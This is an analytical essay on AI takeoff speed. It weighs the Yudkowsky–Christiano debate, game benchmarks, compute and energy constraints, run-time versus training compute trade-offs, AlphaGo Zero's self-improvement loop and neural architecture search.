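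Yudkowsky concluded, more radically, that most of the difference lay in better algorithms. He argued that if a fourfold enlargement of the brain of Australopithecus, an early relative of humans, had been enough, the evolutionary path to us would have been much shorter. If so, a company might cross the gap by finding the right idea, with no extra compute. The "hard takeoff" he described requires AI to do better computer science than its makers did, and to make large gains with chips it already has or can quickly rent, without waiting for a new chip factory.

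Christiano (2018) replied in *Takeoff speeds* that natural selection had hardly favoured scientific ability in chimpanzees. A chimpanzee gains little from being slightly better at designing technology or passing on knowledge, so simple changes that would have greatly improved those skills could go unused for a very long time. Once selection began to favour these skills, they improved fast. AI companies want useful systems from the start, so they are much less likely to leave such simple improvements unused for long.

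Christiano also argued that somebody will build slightly worse versions of very powerful AI first, because they are easier to build, and that these versions would already be transforming the economy. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, which is still extremely fast by everyday standards. In a slow takeoff, sales of the weaker system could pay for training the stronger one.

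A forum post on this exchange, *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, finds Christiano's reply plausible but far from fully convincing. It gives a 50% probability that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only a 30% probability that AI researchers will keep pursuing every simple, powerful improvement. Researchers have missed big improvements before, as when the field dismissed neural networks, which now underlie almost all advanced AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their critical book *Perceptrons*. A late discovery may also have a larger effect than an early one, because an idea that multiplies what researchers can do with their chips produces a bigger jump when they have more chips.

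The post adds that a small improvement in a basic skill can have a large effect. If animals copy a technique correctly 90% of the time, it survives about ten copyings on average, and at 95% it survives about twenty. Something similar could happen with AI, but in the meantime people can do whatever a system does badly, so its usefulness grows more smoothly than an animal's fitness.

Davidson considered a version of the chimpanzee argument that avoids Christiano's objection. In this version, evolution had always selected for speed and had produced cheetahs and falcons, then accidentally produced humans, who built rockets. Astral Codex Ten quotes him as saying he would be only two or three times as likely to see this in a world where a new technique could suddenly transform AI as in one where it couldn't. Astral Codex Ten objects that such a technique need not appear as a small compute gap,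 because it might produce better results with less compute, and someone clever enough might find it today.

That objection seems right. The chimpanzee comparison gives some reason to take a sudden breakthrough seriously, but it is poor evidence for any particular number, because it is a single case and nobody knows how much of the difference came from size, algorithms or culture.

### How long AI took to pass the best humans

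Yudkowsky also argues that the gap is small because all humans sit close together on the scale of possible minds. The "village idiot" and Einstein have nearly identical brains compared with a mouse's, so AI that reaches the village idiot's level should soon pass Einstein's. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* disputes this, arguing that harmful mutations could make people differ greatly in ability even if it were very hard to improve on the best of them. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, even if the machine was hard to design and is hard to improve.

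Games provide better evidence, because AI has already crossed the human range in several of them:

- In chess, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), it took about 49 years to go from beginner level to better than the best human.
- In draughts it took about 38 years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020).
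- In Go it took more than 30 years, as Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, reports.
- In StarCraft it took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020).

Progress was much faster in image recognition, where AI Impacts (2020) found that AI took three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) asks how to reconcile Yudkowsky's compelling argument with decades-long crossings like those in the games.

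Progress that took chess programs half a century with slowly growing budgets might take far less time now, because training compute is growing faster. If the compute available to chess programs doubled every two years, it doubled about 24 times in 49 years, which is a factor of 17 million. Training compute for leading language models grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and at that pace the same increase takes about ten years.

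These crossings also start with beginners, whereas a takeoff from human-level AI starts with professionals. Chess programs took most of their 49 years to reach professional strength. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other, they rose from about 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, when one first surpassed the top human rating. That is about 43 points a year, though the 1957 figure is shaky. By 2020 the best program was rated 3558, a rise of about 47 points a year since 2006, so progress continued at about the same pace after programs passed the best human. But chess programs don't design better chess programs, and AI Impacts acknowledges that its record would be a worse guide to AI that improves itself.

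Go programs improved faster once they reached the top of the human range. AlphaGo, made by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the world's top-ranked player in May 2017. By October a new version, which had learned only by playing against itself, could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. That win rate implies a lead of about 360 Elo points. Davidson calculated that each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points to AlphaGo's rating, so the improvement was equivalent to about one doubling at most.

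These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much more training compute a superhuman system needs than a human-level one. The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional. Go professionals start at a rating of about 2700, and the best human is about 1,100 points higher, at 3800. A superintelligent player would be another 2,200 points above that, or 3,300 above the weakest professionals. At 300 to 700 points per doubling, closing that gap takes 5 to 11 doublings of training compute, a factor of roughly 30 to 2,000. The factor would be smaller if we started from the median professional instead of the weakest.

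Davidson's figures for brains lead to an estimate at the top of this range. If the best experts are 60 IQ points above the median professional, superintelligence is 180 points above the median professional, which would take forty successive 10% increases in model size. The model would end up about 45 times as large and take about 2,000 times as much compute to train.

I would not put much weight on the agreement between the two.

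IQ ranks people against each other and has no clear meaning 180 points above a professional, and the link between brain size and IQ may partly reflect childhood nutrition and other causes. Go has perfect feedback and unlimited practice games, which most research lacks. A gap of 30 to a few thousand is a reasonable working range, but the true figure could easily be outside it.

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on tests of AI models, has risen by 14 points a year since companies introduced models that reason at length before they answer. If effective compute grew about twelvefold a year over that time, each tenfold increase in effective compute brought about 13 points. A 2,000-fold gap would then be worth about 43 points, or three years at the recent pace. Nobody knows what score a human-level or superhuman system would get, so the index can't be used to confirm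 the size of the gap.

### How long a gap takes to close

If effective training compute grows by the same factor every year, then

years to close the gap = log(gap) / log(yearly growth factor)

| Yearly growth in effective compute | 100-fold gap | 2,000-fold gap | 10,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 5.0 years | 8.3 years | 10.1 years |
| 5-fold | 2.9 years | 4.7 years | 5.7 years |
| 12-fold | 1.9 years | 3.1 years | 3.7 years |

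A 100-fold gap takes half as long to close as a 10,000-fold one, because 10,000 is 100 times 100. Uncertainty about the size of the gap therefore matters less than it first appears to. Davidson's range, from 10 to 100 million, covers seven orders of magnitude, but at twelvefold growth a year the gap would take between 11 months and 7.4 years to close.

The growth rate in the table's top row assumes that a company makes no software progress and keeps a constant share of the world's chips, since world sales of AI computing power are growing 2.5-fold a year. The middle row also assumes no software progress, but matches the recent growth of the largest training runs. If software also becomes two to three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 10-fold to 15-fold a year, and the bottom row is in that range.

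None of these rates would take a company across a 2,000-fold gap in less than a year. Davidson expects a company to cross it that quickly because automated researchers would speed up software progress. If ten times the research effort produced ten times the progress, software that now doubles in efficiency once a year would double ten times in a year, a gain of about 1,000-fold without buying more chips. Whether extra effort would produce nearly that much progress is a separate question from the size of the gap.

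### Why the largest runs have grown faster than the supply of chips

Training runs have grown fivefold a year, while chip sales have grown only 2.5-fold. Part of the difference comes from longer runs. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year and expects it to reach a practical limit around 2027. The remaining factor of about 1.4 probably comes mainly from companies using a larger share of the world's chips for a single run.

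Neither source of growth can last. Epoch AI points out that once the leading developers have a large share of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. If both sources ran out and chip sales kept growing at their present pace, the largest runs would grow 2.5-fold a year. If software efficiency also doubled each year, effective compute would grow fivefold a year, and a 2,000-fold gap would take nearly five years to close instead of about three.

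Even so, growth is faster than older forecasts assumed. Cotra's biological anchors report, as Davidson summarises it, assumes that effective compute in the largest training run grows about 2.3-fold a year at first, including gains from hardware, spending and software. At that rate, closing a 10,000-fold gap would take 11 years.

A company can also get ahead of the trend by moving chips from its customers and experiments to a single training run. If it normally uses a tenth of its chips for its largest run and instead used eight tenths, the run could be eight times as large, which is about 15 months of growth at the recent rate. During that run, it would lose revenue and do little research. Moving the remaining chips could make its next run at most a quarter larger, and after that it would have to wait for more chips.

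Outsiders might notice such a move. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes estimates of how much compute leading developers use for research, training and inference. However, these estimates might not show a sudden change until the training run was well under way.

A government, or a company with enough money, could go further and take over other companies' chips. At the start of 2026 the world had over 15 million H100 equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). An H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If all of them worked on one model for three months at 40% of their rated speed, they would perform about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly 90 times the training compute of Grok 4, the largest known run. The real limit was lower, because coordinating so many chips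 in different places would be extremely difficult.

In 2023 Davidson thought companies could still raise the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and that this factor would fall to between 10 and 100 by 2030. The calculation for Grok 4 suggests it had already fallen below 100 by the start of 2026. Investors also moved earlier than he expected. According to Astral Codex Ten, he guessed they would "wake up" to AI's potential around 2034.

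This makes a sudden jump during takeoff somewhat less likely. In Davidson's simple calculation, which leaves out AI automation, a company crosses a 100-fold gap in two to three years, with a factor of ten coming just from using a larger share of the world's chips. If companies have already made that increase when takeoff begins, crossing the same gap takes five years at the 2.5-fold yearly growth he assumed would follow it.

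### Chips, power and money

Growth in chip production has already slowed. Additions of new computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and then settled at the present rate. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips.

Individual sites are still growing quickly. The largest data centre had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. That pace can't continue forever if the world's supply of chips grows more slowly.

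Electricity supply is a constraint that takes longer to ease. In January 2026 the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses, and by July they needed tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year and chips became no more efficient, 10 gigawatts would become about 390 after four years, not far below the average electricity use of the United States. Demand will grow more slowly than this because newer chips do more work per watt. But power stations and grid connections take years to build, and better algorithms can't speed up their construction much.

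Money may run short sooner. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building. Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, as Cotra's report assumed, buyers would have to spend about 1.9 times as much each year to keep the total computing power of chips sold growing 2.5-fold a year. Within four years they would be spending $13 trillion a year, about an eighth of the world's present output. Unless chips improve much faster or buyers find a great deal of new revenue, the current trend can last only a few more years.

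Takeoff itself could supply that revenue. People earn about $50 trillion a year worldwide, so Davidson estimates that AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks might add about $10 trillion a year to world output. If AI companies kept a tenth of this, it would cover all of today's capital spending on AI. Human-level AI could be worth several times more.

This money would help much more in a takeoff lasting years than in one lasting months, because customers need time to adopt a new system and chip makers need time to build factories. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, it grows only 2.2-fold in six months. A company that wanted to train a superhuman system within months of reaching human level would have to rely almost entirely on existing chips, by taking them from other uses or by finding much better software.

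## Can more computation at run time replace more training?

A company that can't pay for a larger training run can use more computation on each answer from the model it already has. Chess programs have always relied on this, and leading language models have too since OpenAI announced its first reasoning model in late 2024. If run-time computation is a good enough substitute for training, the first superhuman results could come from a model whose quick answers are no better than a professional's.

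### Ways to spend more on an answer

The simplest way to use more computation at run time is to let the model write more before it answers. In a long chain of reasoning it can break a problem into steps and try another approach when one fails, but to benefit it has to recognise when a step has gone wrong. Language models became much better at this once companies trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and the training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) compares Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the non-reasoning model it was probably built from. When both wrote answers of the same length, the reasoning model did only slightly better at competition mathematics. Most of its gain came from its ability to make good use of a chain of reasoning about 30 times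 as long.

A company can also run the model many times and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500. These extra attempts are of little use unless someone can pick out the right answers. A computer can quickly run a program against a set of tests or check every step of a formal proof, but there is no comparable check for a business plan.

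Even a small flaw in the check matters when right answers are rare. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 is right, and the check accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in 1,000. About ten of every eleven accepted answers will be wrong, and making more attempts doesn't change that proportion.

Tree search extends this kind of selection to unfinished answers. The system considers several possible next steps, estimates how promising each one is, and uses most of its computation to extend the best ones. It therefore needs a way to judge unfinished answers, such as estimating who is winning partway through a board game.

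Teams of agents can work on parts of a job at the same time, or one agent can combine the others' answers. *Agents running in parallel get there faster* points out that this uses many more tokens without making the user wait much longer, but that tasks are hard to split among agents.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested how much these choices matter. They gave six leading models tasks in programming, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Each attempt had a limit of between 5 and 30 million tokens, 10 to 1,000 times the usual allowance. The models could submit answers repeatedly. In one version of the experiment they were told after each submission whether it was right, and in the other they received only an acknowledgement.

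Letting models resubmit answers raised scores on every set of tasks. Feedback helped most on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Dividing the tokens among separate attempts worked best on questions that a model answers without tools, and worst on tasks where it has to build on its own earlier work. When nobody has solved a problem, a model can be told whether its answer is right only if a program can check it, so the scores with feedback overstate what the same models could do on most new problems.

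### How much training can it replace?

The cleanest measurement of this trade-off comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The programs used DeepMind's AlphaZero method, which combines a network with tree search, so Jones could vary training and search separately. On a 9 × 9 board, a program with ten times the training compute needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. Each further tenfold increase in training allowed a similar reduction, until the search covered only a single position.

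Jones had expected the same improvement to take far less compute at run time than in training, and was surprised that the two could be traded for each other at nearly equal rates. His explanation for any difference is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve the network's play in all of them.

Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson (2023), extended the analysis of Hex and added other methods. For programming, they used results from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that generates many programs for each problem. They compared its results when it could submit only ten of those programs with its results when it could test them all.

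*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares published results for reasoning models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14.

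| Task and method | Increase in run-time compute | Training compute it replaces | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, tree search | 15-fold | 10-fold | Jones |
| Hex, tree search, weak play | 40-fold | 10-fold | Epoch AI |
| Hex, tree search, strong play | 13-fold | 40-fold | Epoch AI |
| Programming, ten answers submitted | 28-fold | 10-fold | Epoch AI |
| Programming, every answer tested | 1,000,000-fold | 1,000-fold | Epoch AI |
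| Science questions, longer reasoning | 14-fold (in tokens) | 10-fold | Ruiloba Portilla |

The figure for science questions is the closest to current practice, but also the roughest. A model with less training is usually smaller, so it uses fewer operations per token. If computation per token grows with the square root of training compute, generating 14 times the tokens takes only about 4.5 times the computation. The comparison also groups models by training compute rather than age, so some of the advantage of the larger training runs may come from newer methods.

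The millionfold figure for programming deserves even less trust. Villalobos and Atkinson got it by extending a curve over twice the range of their data, and they found that extra attempts stopped helping on a set of easier mathematics problems.

### Converting one into the other

For a rough conversion, let *s* be the number of orders of magnitude of training compute that one order of magnitude of run-time compute replaces. Then

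equivalent increase in training compute = (increase in run-time compute)ˢ

Jones's result for Hex implies that *s* is about 0.85. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord suggests 0.7 for language models. If *s* is 0.7, spending 1,000 times as much computation on each answer is equivalent to about 126 times as much training.

The working range given earlier was that a superhuman system takes 30 to a few thousand times as much compute to train as a human-level one. Making up a 30-fold gap at run time would take about 130 times the computation per answer, so a company with enough chips to run a million human-level workers could run about 7,700 superhuman ones. Making up a 2,000-fold gap would take about 52,000 times the computation per answer, and the same chips could run only about 19.

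Even those 19 are probably out of reach, because extra run-time computation usually stops replacing training long before that point. Villalobos and Atkinson expect a single method to save about one order of magnitude of training computation, and the best combinations two or three, unless answers are easy to check. The savings from methods that work in the same way don't add up. For example, tree search and repeated attempts both run the model many times. In the board game Hex, extra run-time computation can no longer replace training as a program approaches perfect play.

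Ruiloba Portilla found that, for models from every half-year examined, scores level off beyond some number of tokens. Models with more training scored higher at any length of reasoning, so the best results needed both. OpenAI released two models on the same day, the larger trained with nine times as much compute as the smaller. Extra reasoning helped the larger model about five times as much as the smaller one on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but it helped the smaller model more on another test, tau2-bench. The larger model generally had the advantage on the harder tests, which makes it less likely that a modest model could reach superhuman ability through a great deal of reasoning.

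However, the point at which extra tokens stop helping has risen. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used to find that larger token budgets barely improved models' performance on cybersecurity tasks, because the models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. According to AISI, new models since November 2025 have been able to benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the best models, when limited to 2.5 million tokens, have an 80% success rate on cybersecurity tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With a limit of 50 million tokens, they have the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours.

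Part of this gain has little to do with intelligence, because longer tasks take more steps. Even the successful attempts that used the fewest tokens needed more of them on tasks that take people longer. No model completed one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. In that case, more tokens let a model finish work it already knew how to do. Solving a problem that no expert can solve in any amount of time is a harder test of whether run-time compute can replace training.

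### Why a company would spend similar amounts on both

Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, while a single pass through the finished model, which produces one token, takes about 3 × 10¹¹, so a trillion passes use as much computation as the training. Making an answer a thousand times more expensive therefore hardly matters to a company that asks one question, but doing so for every answer would be ruinous for a company with hundreds of millions of customers.

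In Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (2024), Ege Erdil worked out how to divide computation between training a model and running it so that the total is as small as possible. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of computation to train a model and 100 units to run it. If ten times as much training computation lets the company provide equally good answers with a tenth of the run-time computation, it can use 10 units for each, reducing its total from 101 units to 20.

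The general rule allows for unequal exchange rates. If β orders of magnitude of training compute replace α orders of magnitude of run-time compute, total cost is lowest when

share spent on training = α / (α + β)

At Jones's exchange rate for Hex, α is 1.18 when β is 1, and the company should spend 54% on training. If ten times the training replaced a hundred times the run-time compute, training's share would be only two thirds. The exchange rate would have to be far more lopsided than most of the measurements suggest before the company should spend ten times as much on training as on running the system, or the reverse.

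OpenAI's figures from the time roughly fit. It was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Training a large model took about 10 trillion tokens. Processing a token in training takes about three times as much compute as generating one, so training the model took about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens.

A company that follows Erdil's rule plans to spend about as much on running a model as on training it. The large number of copies that people calculate from its training budget is therefore roughly the number it already intended to run, many of them for customers, so the copies are much less of a surprise than the word "overhang" implies.

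Under this rule, a company that reaches human level through very long reasoning also has a strong reason to train again. Like the company that spends 1 unit of computation on training and 100 on answers, it could train more and then run more copies on the same chips. The shortage of copies might last only until the next training run ends. Erdil acknowledges that this works only while computation can still be moved from answers to training. If a company has already used every known way to do that, answers can continue to require a lot of computation.

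While run-time computation can be exchanged for training, growth in hardware is also more valuable. In an example from Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many*, a company uses 10²⁶ FLOP for training and another 10²⁶ for running copies. It can double its output by running twice as many copies, or by doubling the training compute so that each copy gets twice as much done. Doing both gives it four times the output for twice the computation. According to the same analysis, the exchange reaches its limit after a few orders of magnitude.

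### Turning expensive answers into a better model

A company can also train on the answers its model produces through long reasoning. If these are better than the model's quick guesses, the company can train a new model to give the better answers quickly. The new model may then produce still better answers by reasoning at length, and the company can repeat the process.

AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught version of AlphaGo, combined a neural network with tree search, as Ord explains. Given a position, the network estimated how likely a skilled player was to choose each move and which player would win. On its own, the network played by something like intuition. Tree search ran the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead, and so found better moves.

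In each round the program played 25,000 games against itself using this search. Training then brought the network's first guess at a move closer to the move the search had favoured, and its prediction of the winner closer to the actual result. The improved network made the next round of search stronger.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, because its network could not learn to match the moves its search chose any more closely. With search, its rating was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the earlier version.

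Without search, AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating was 3,055, about the level of a human professional. The training loop had used a great deal of search to turn a network that started from random play into one that could match professionals with little computation per move. Yet the finished program still needed search at every move to play far above the human level. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that a loop of this kind can take a system past the best humans, but weaker evidence that the resulting superhuman ability will be cheap to run.

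Go suited the method unusually well because it offers perfect feedback and unlimited practice, and because deeper search reliably finds better moves. None of this requires a human to recognise good play, so human skill did not limit performance.

Programming and formal mathematics come closest to these conditions. A model can attempt a proof thousands of times, and the company can train the next model on the attempts that pass a computer's check. The check works even on proofs that no mathematician could have found. However, a proof can pass even if the theorem wasn't worth proving, and software tests can miss mistakes.

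The rules of Go determine who won, but in open-ended work somebody has to judge the results. Ord suggests that a company might generate many essays, edit each several times, score them for originality, insight and freedom from errors, and train only on the best. If the judge is another model that favours confident prose, each round will produce more confident prose. With human judges, the essays can improve only in ways that the judges notice. For other work, such as a plan for running a business, it may take years to find out whether the result is good.

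AISI's measurements support this. On HealthBench, which grades a model's answers to medical questions against criteria written by doctors, every model stopped improving within its usual compute budget. If extra reasoning doesn't produce better answers, the next model gains nothing from training on those answers.

It is unknown whether the loop would work for language models in general. Ord warns that it might level off quickly, need ever larger models, or take years of engineering. Some evidence suggests that companies could afford to try. Ruiloba Portilla finds that developers are training models that are smaller, relative to their training compute, than the size that would make training cheapest. Smaller models make long answers cheaper to generate in bulk, but companies would also want them for serving customers, so the finding doesn't show that anyone is running the loop.

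Reinforcement learning on problems with known answers trains a model on the results of its own attempts. Ord estimates from OpenAI's published charts that raising a model's score on a mathematics competition from 20% to 80% takes either 100 times as much reasoning per problem or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Companies could afford such increases at first because they were using very little reinforcement learning. Once it takes as much compute as the rest of training, as xAI's charts suggest it did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5.

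Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that Ord's estimate depends on a few points in OpenAI's charts, and that better methods can change the slope. In one published comparison, at a much smaller scale, a newer reinforcement learning method improved more than twice as fast with added compute as an older one. An improvement of that size would erase the disadvantage Ord found. The measured exchange rate is better read as a description of OpenAI's methods in 2024 and 2025 than as a general law.

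### Will superhuman results spread slowly?

If run-time compute gets a system to human level or beyond, its owner can run far fewer copies at first than if training had done so, and each copy may cost more to run than a person costs to employ. Ord points out that researchers could then study the first systems, and governments could see what those systems do, before they had much effect on the economy.

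That would slow the spread of superhuman AI through the economy, but it might not slow takeoff as much. Companies can reserve their most expensive answers for their most valuable questions, including, as Villalobos and Atkinson point out, questions in their own AI research. One laboratory could have a few thousand superhuman AI researchers that the public might know little about, and they could affect the pace of progress more than hundreds of millions of ordinary assistants outside it.

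More computation at run time should help most in mathematics, because the answers are so easy to check. In the 2026 experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, kept rising well beyond the usual limit of 1 million tokens. The models also wrote code to test ideas before submitting an answer. The experiment used only twelve of the problems, so the exact scores deserve little weight, but scores rose in the same way on several larger sets of tasks in other fields.

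The cost of reaching a given score on FrontierMath can also fall quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell about threefold in those eight months. Across tasks more generally, it estimates that the cost of a given result falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year.

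At these rates, the superhuman answer in the earlier example, which costs 130 times as much as a human-level one, would fall to the human-level price in about two to three years. Costs are falling partly because companies already train small models to imitate larger ones, which is half of AlphaGo Zero's loop. In the other half, the new model reasons its way to answers that the old one could not reach. If companies can do both, and each round takes weeks, superhuman answers could reach that price much sooner. It could also take longer, because Epoch AI suspects that models below some size can't be capable agents.

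Patel expects AI to produce many results in AI development next, as it has in mathematics. How well the comparison holds depends on what researchers are trying to improve. A program can check in seconds whether new code runs faster, and a company can measure a small model's error within hours. But checking that an idea still works in the largest models may take weeks and thousands of chips, however much a model reasons.

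## Can automated search find much better architectures?

A neural network's architecture specifies its operations and how they connect. Nearly all leading language models use versions of the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. If an automated search could find another advance as large as the transformer, effective compute would jump without any new chips.

Researchers call the automated version of this work neural architecture search. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides it into three parts. People define a search space, the set of designs the computer may consider. A search method picks candidates from that space, and an evaluation method estimates how well each would perform after full training. The search method usually uses these estimates to choose its next candidates. At the end, researchers fully train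 the best design.

A search space usually consists of many small choices. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, searched for a block that a language model would use again and again. The block had 12 steps, and for each one the search picked one of four operations and an earlier step to take input from. This allows more than 10¹⁵ blocks, far too many to test. What a search costs depends on how many it does test:

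search cost = number of candidates × cost of testing each one

The surest test is to train the candidate, which made the early searches very expensive.

### From 800 chips to one

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) used one neural network to design others. The designer network wrote a description of an image classifier, which the system then built and trained for 50 passes over 45,000 images. The designer received a larger reward when the classifier was more accurate. The search tested 12,800 classifiers on 800 GPUs, the graphics chips that most AI runs on. It took two weeks, according to *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of 1,000 papers. That is about 270,000 GPU-hours, or 21 per classifier.

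The best design misclassified 3.65% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The previous best network with a similar architecture was only 0.09 percentage points worse, and a hand-designed network of another kind did better, at 3.46%.

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) replaced the designer network with a simple form of evolution. The program kept a population of 100 trained networks. In each round it drew 25 at random, copied the most accurate, made one random change to the copy, trained it, and discarded the oldest network in the population. It tested 20,000 networks in about a week on 450 GPUs, or roughly four GPU-hours each. An enlarged version of the best network set a record of 83.9% accuracy on the ImageNet photographs. But people had fixed the overall layout and the permitted operations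 in advance, and they also chose how much to enlarge the result.

Earlier searches trained each candidate network, recorded its accuracy and discarded its trained parameters. Pham and colleagues reduced the computation needed for each trial by reusing those parameters. Their system, ENAS, trained one large network that contained every candidate, so each new candidate could start with parameters already trained in others. The search took less than 16 hours on a single GPU, while an earlier search by Google took 32,400 to 43,200 GPU-hours, more than a thousand times as much. The resulting image classifier had an error rate of 2.89%, slightly worse than the 2.65% from Google's search.

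Testing networks with shared parameters takes less compute but is less reliable. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that the shared parameters have to be a compromise between the networks, so none of them performs as well as it would alone. A search may therefore reject the best design because sharing lowers its performance the most.

### Random choices did nearly as well

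Li and Talwalkar tested how much the search methods contributed. They picked designs at random from the spaces those methods searched, trained each briefly, and at each stage continued training only the most promising quarter. On CIFAR-10, the resulting design had an error rate of 2.85%, against the 2.89% Pham and colleagues published for ENAS. On Penn Treebank, a standard body of text, it reached a perplexity of 56.4, against a published 56.3. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Earlier comparisons had made random search look much weaker, partly because they tried only between one and 24 random designs, while Li and Talwalkar tried over 300 on Penn Treebank.

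Choosing architectures at random while sharing parameters between them did better still, at 55.5, the best result any automated search had achieved on that test. A second run with different random numbers scored 56.5, so chance produced differences as large as those between rival methods. A model designed by people had already done better, at 54.4.

If random choice does this well, most designs in the space must be fairly good, and much of the credit belongs to the people who chose the space. The search method still matters somewhat. Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each with full training, and random search came last.

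Google researchers tried the same approach on the transformer itself. In 2019 they used evolution to find the Evolved Transformer, one version of which translated as well as the large original with about 38% fewer parameters. In 2021 they searched among more basic operations and found Primer, an architecture with which a language model of 500 million parameters could reach a given quality using about a quarter of the usual training compute. *Primer* (2021) attributes most of the gain to two small changes, squaring the output of a simple function inside the network and mixing information from neighbouring tokens.

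Developers have adopted parts of these designs, but neither full design has replaced the standard transformer. Nvidia used the squared function in its Nemotron-4 models, while Meta's Llama models use a human-designed alternative. If Primer's fourfold saving had carried over to the largest models, companies that spend billions on training would have had a strong reason to adopt the whole design.

### Language models as designers

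Older search systems could choose only among options that people had listed, whereas a language model can write any program. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and an evolutionary method chooses which programs the models see and try to improve next.

AlphaEvolve made small improvements to Google's own computing. It sped up an important piece of Gemini's training code by 23%, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. These figures imply that the code took up only about 5% of training time, so speeding it up further could never have saved more than that. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule work in data centres, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing power, and simplified a circuit that went into one of Google's AI chips. Google DeepMind did not say in its announcement how much compute the searches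 used.

Faster code for the same calculation gives the same model, so it is easy to check whether such gains hold at full scale. But a new architecture changes what the model learns, and researchers have to train a model with it to find out whether it is better.

The gains are larger where engineers have done less work. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that Meta's system for writing low-level chip code achieved speedups of 1.25 to 17 times over standard versions, but its code was only competitive with what experts write by hand. Its main advantage over the experts was that it cut the work from weeks to hours.

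Simple methods have again proved hard to beat. *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2025) found that a baseline that repeatedly prompts a language model for random changes to a program matched AlphaEvolve on four of nine of AlphaEvolve's own problems. Some of the credit for AlphaEvolve's results may belong to the people who set up the problems.

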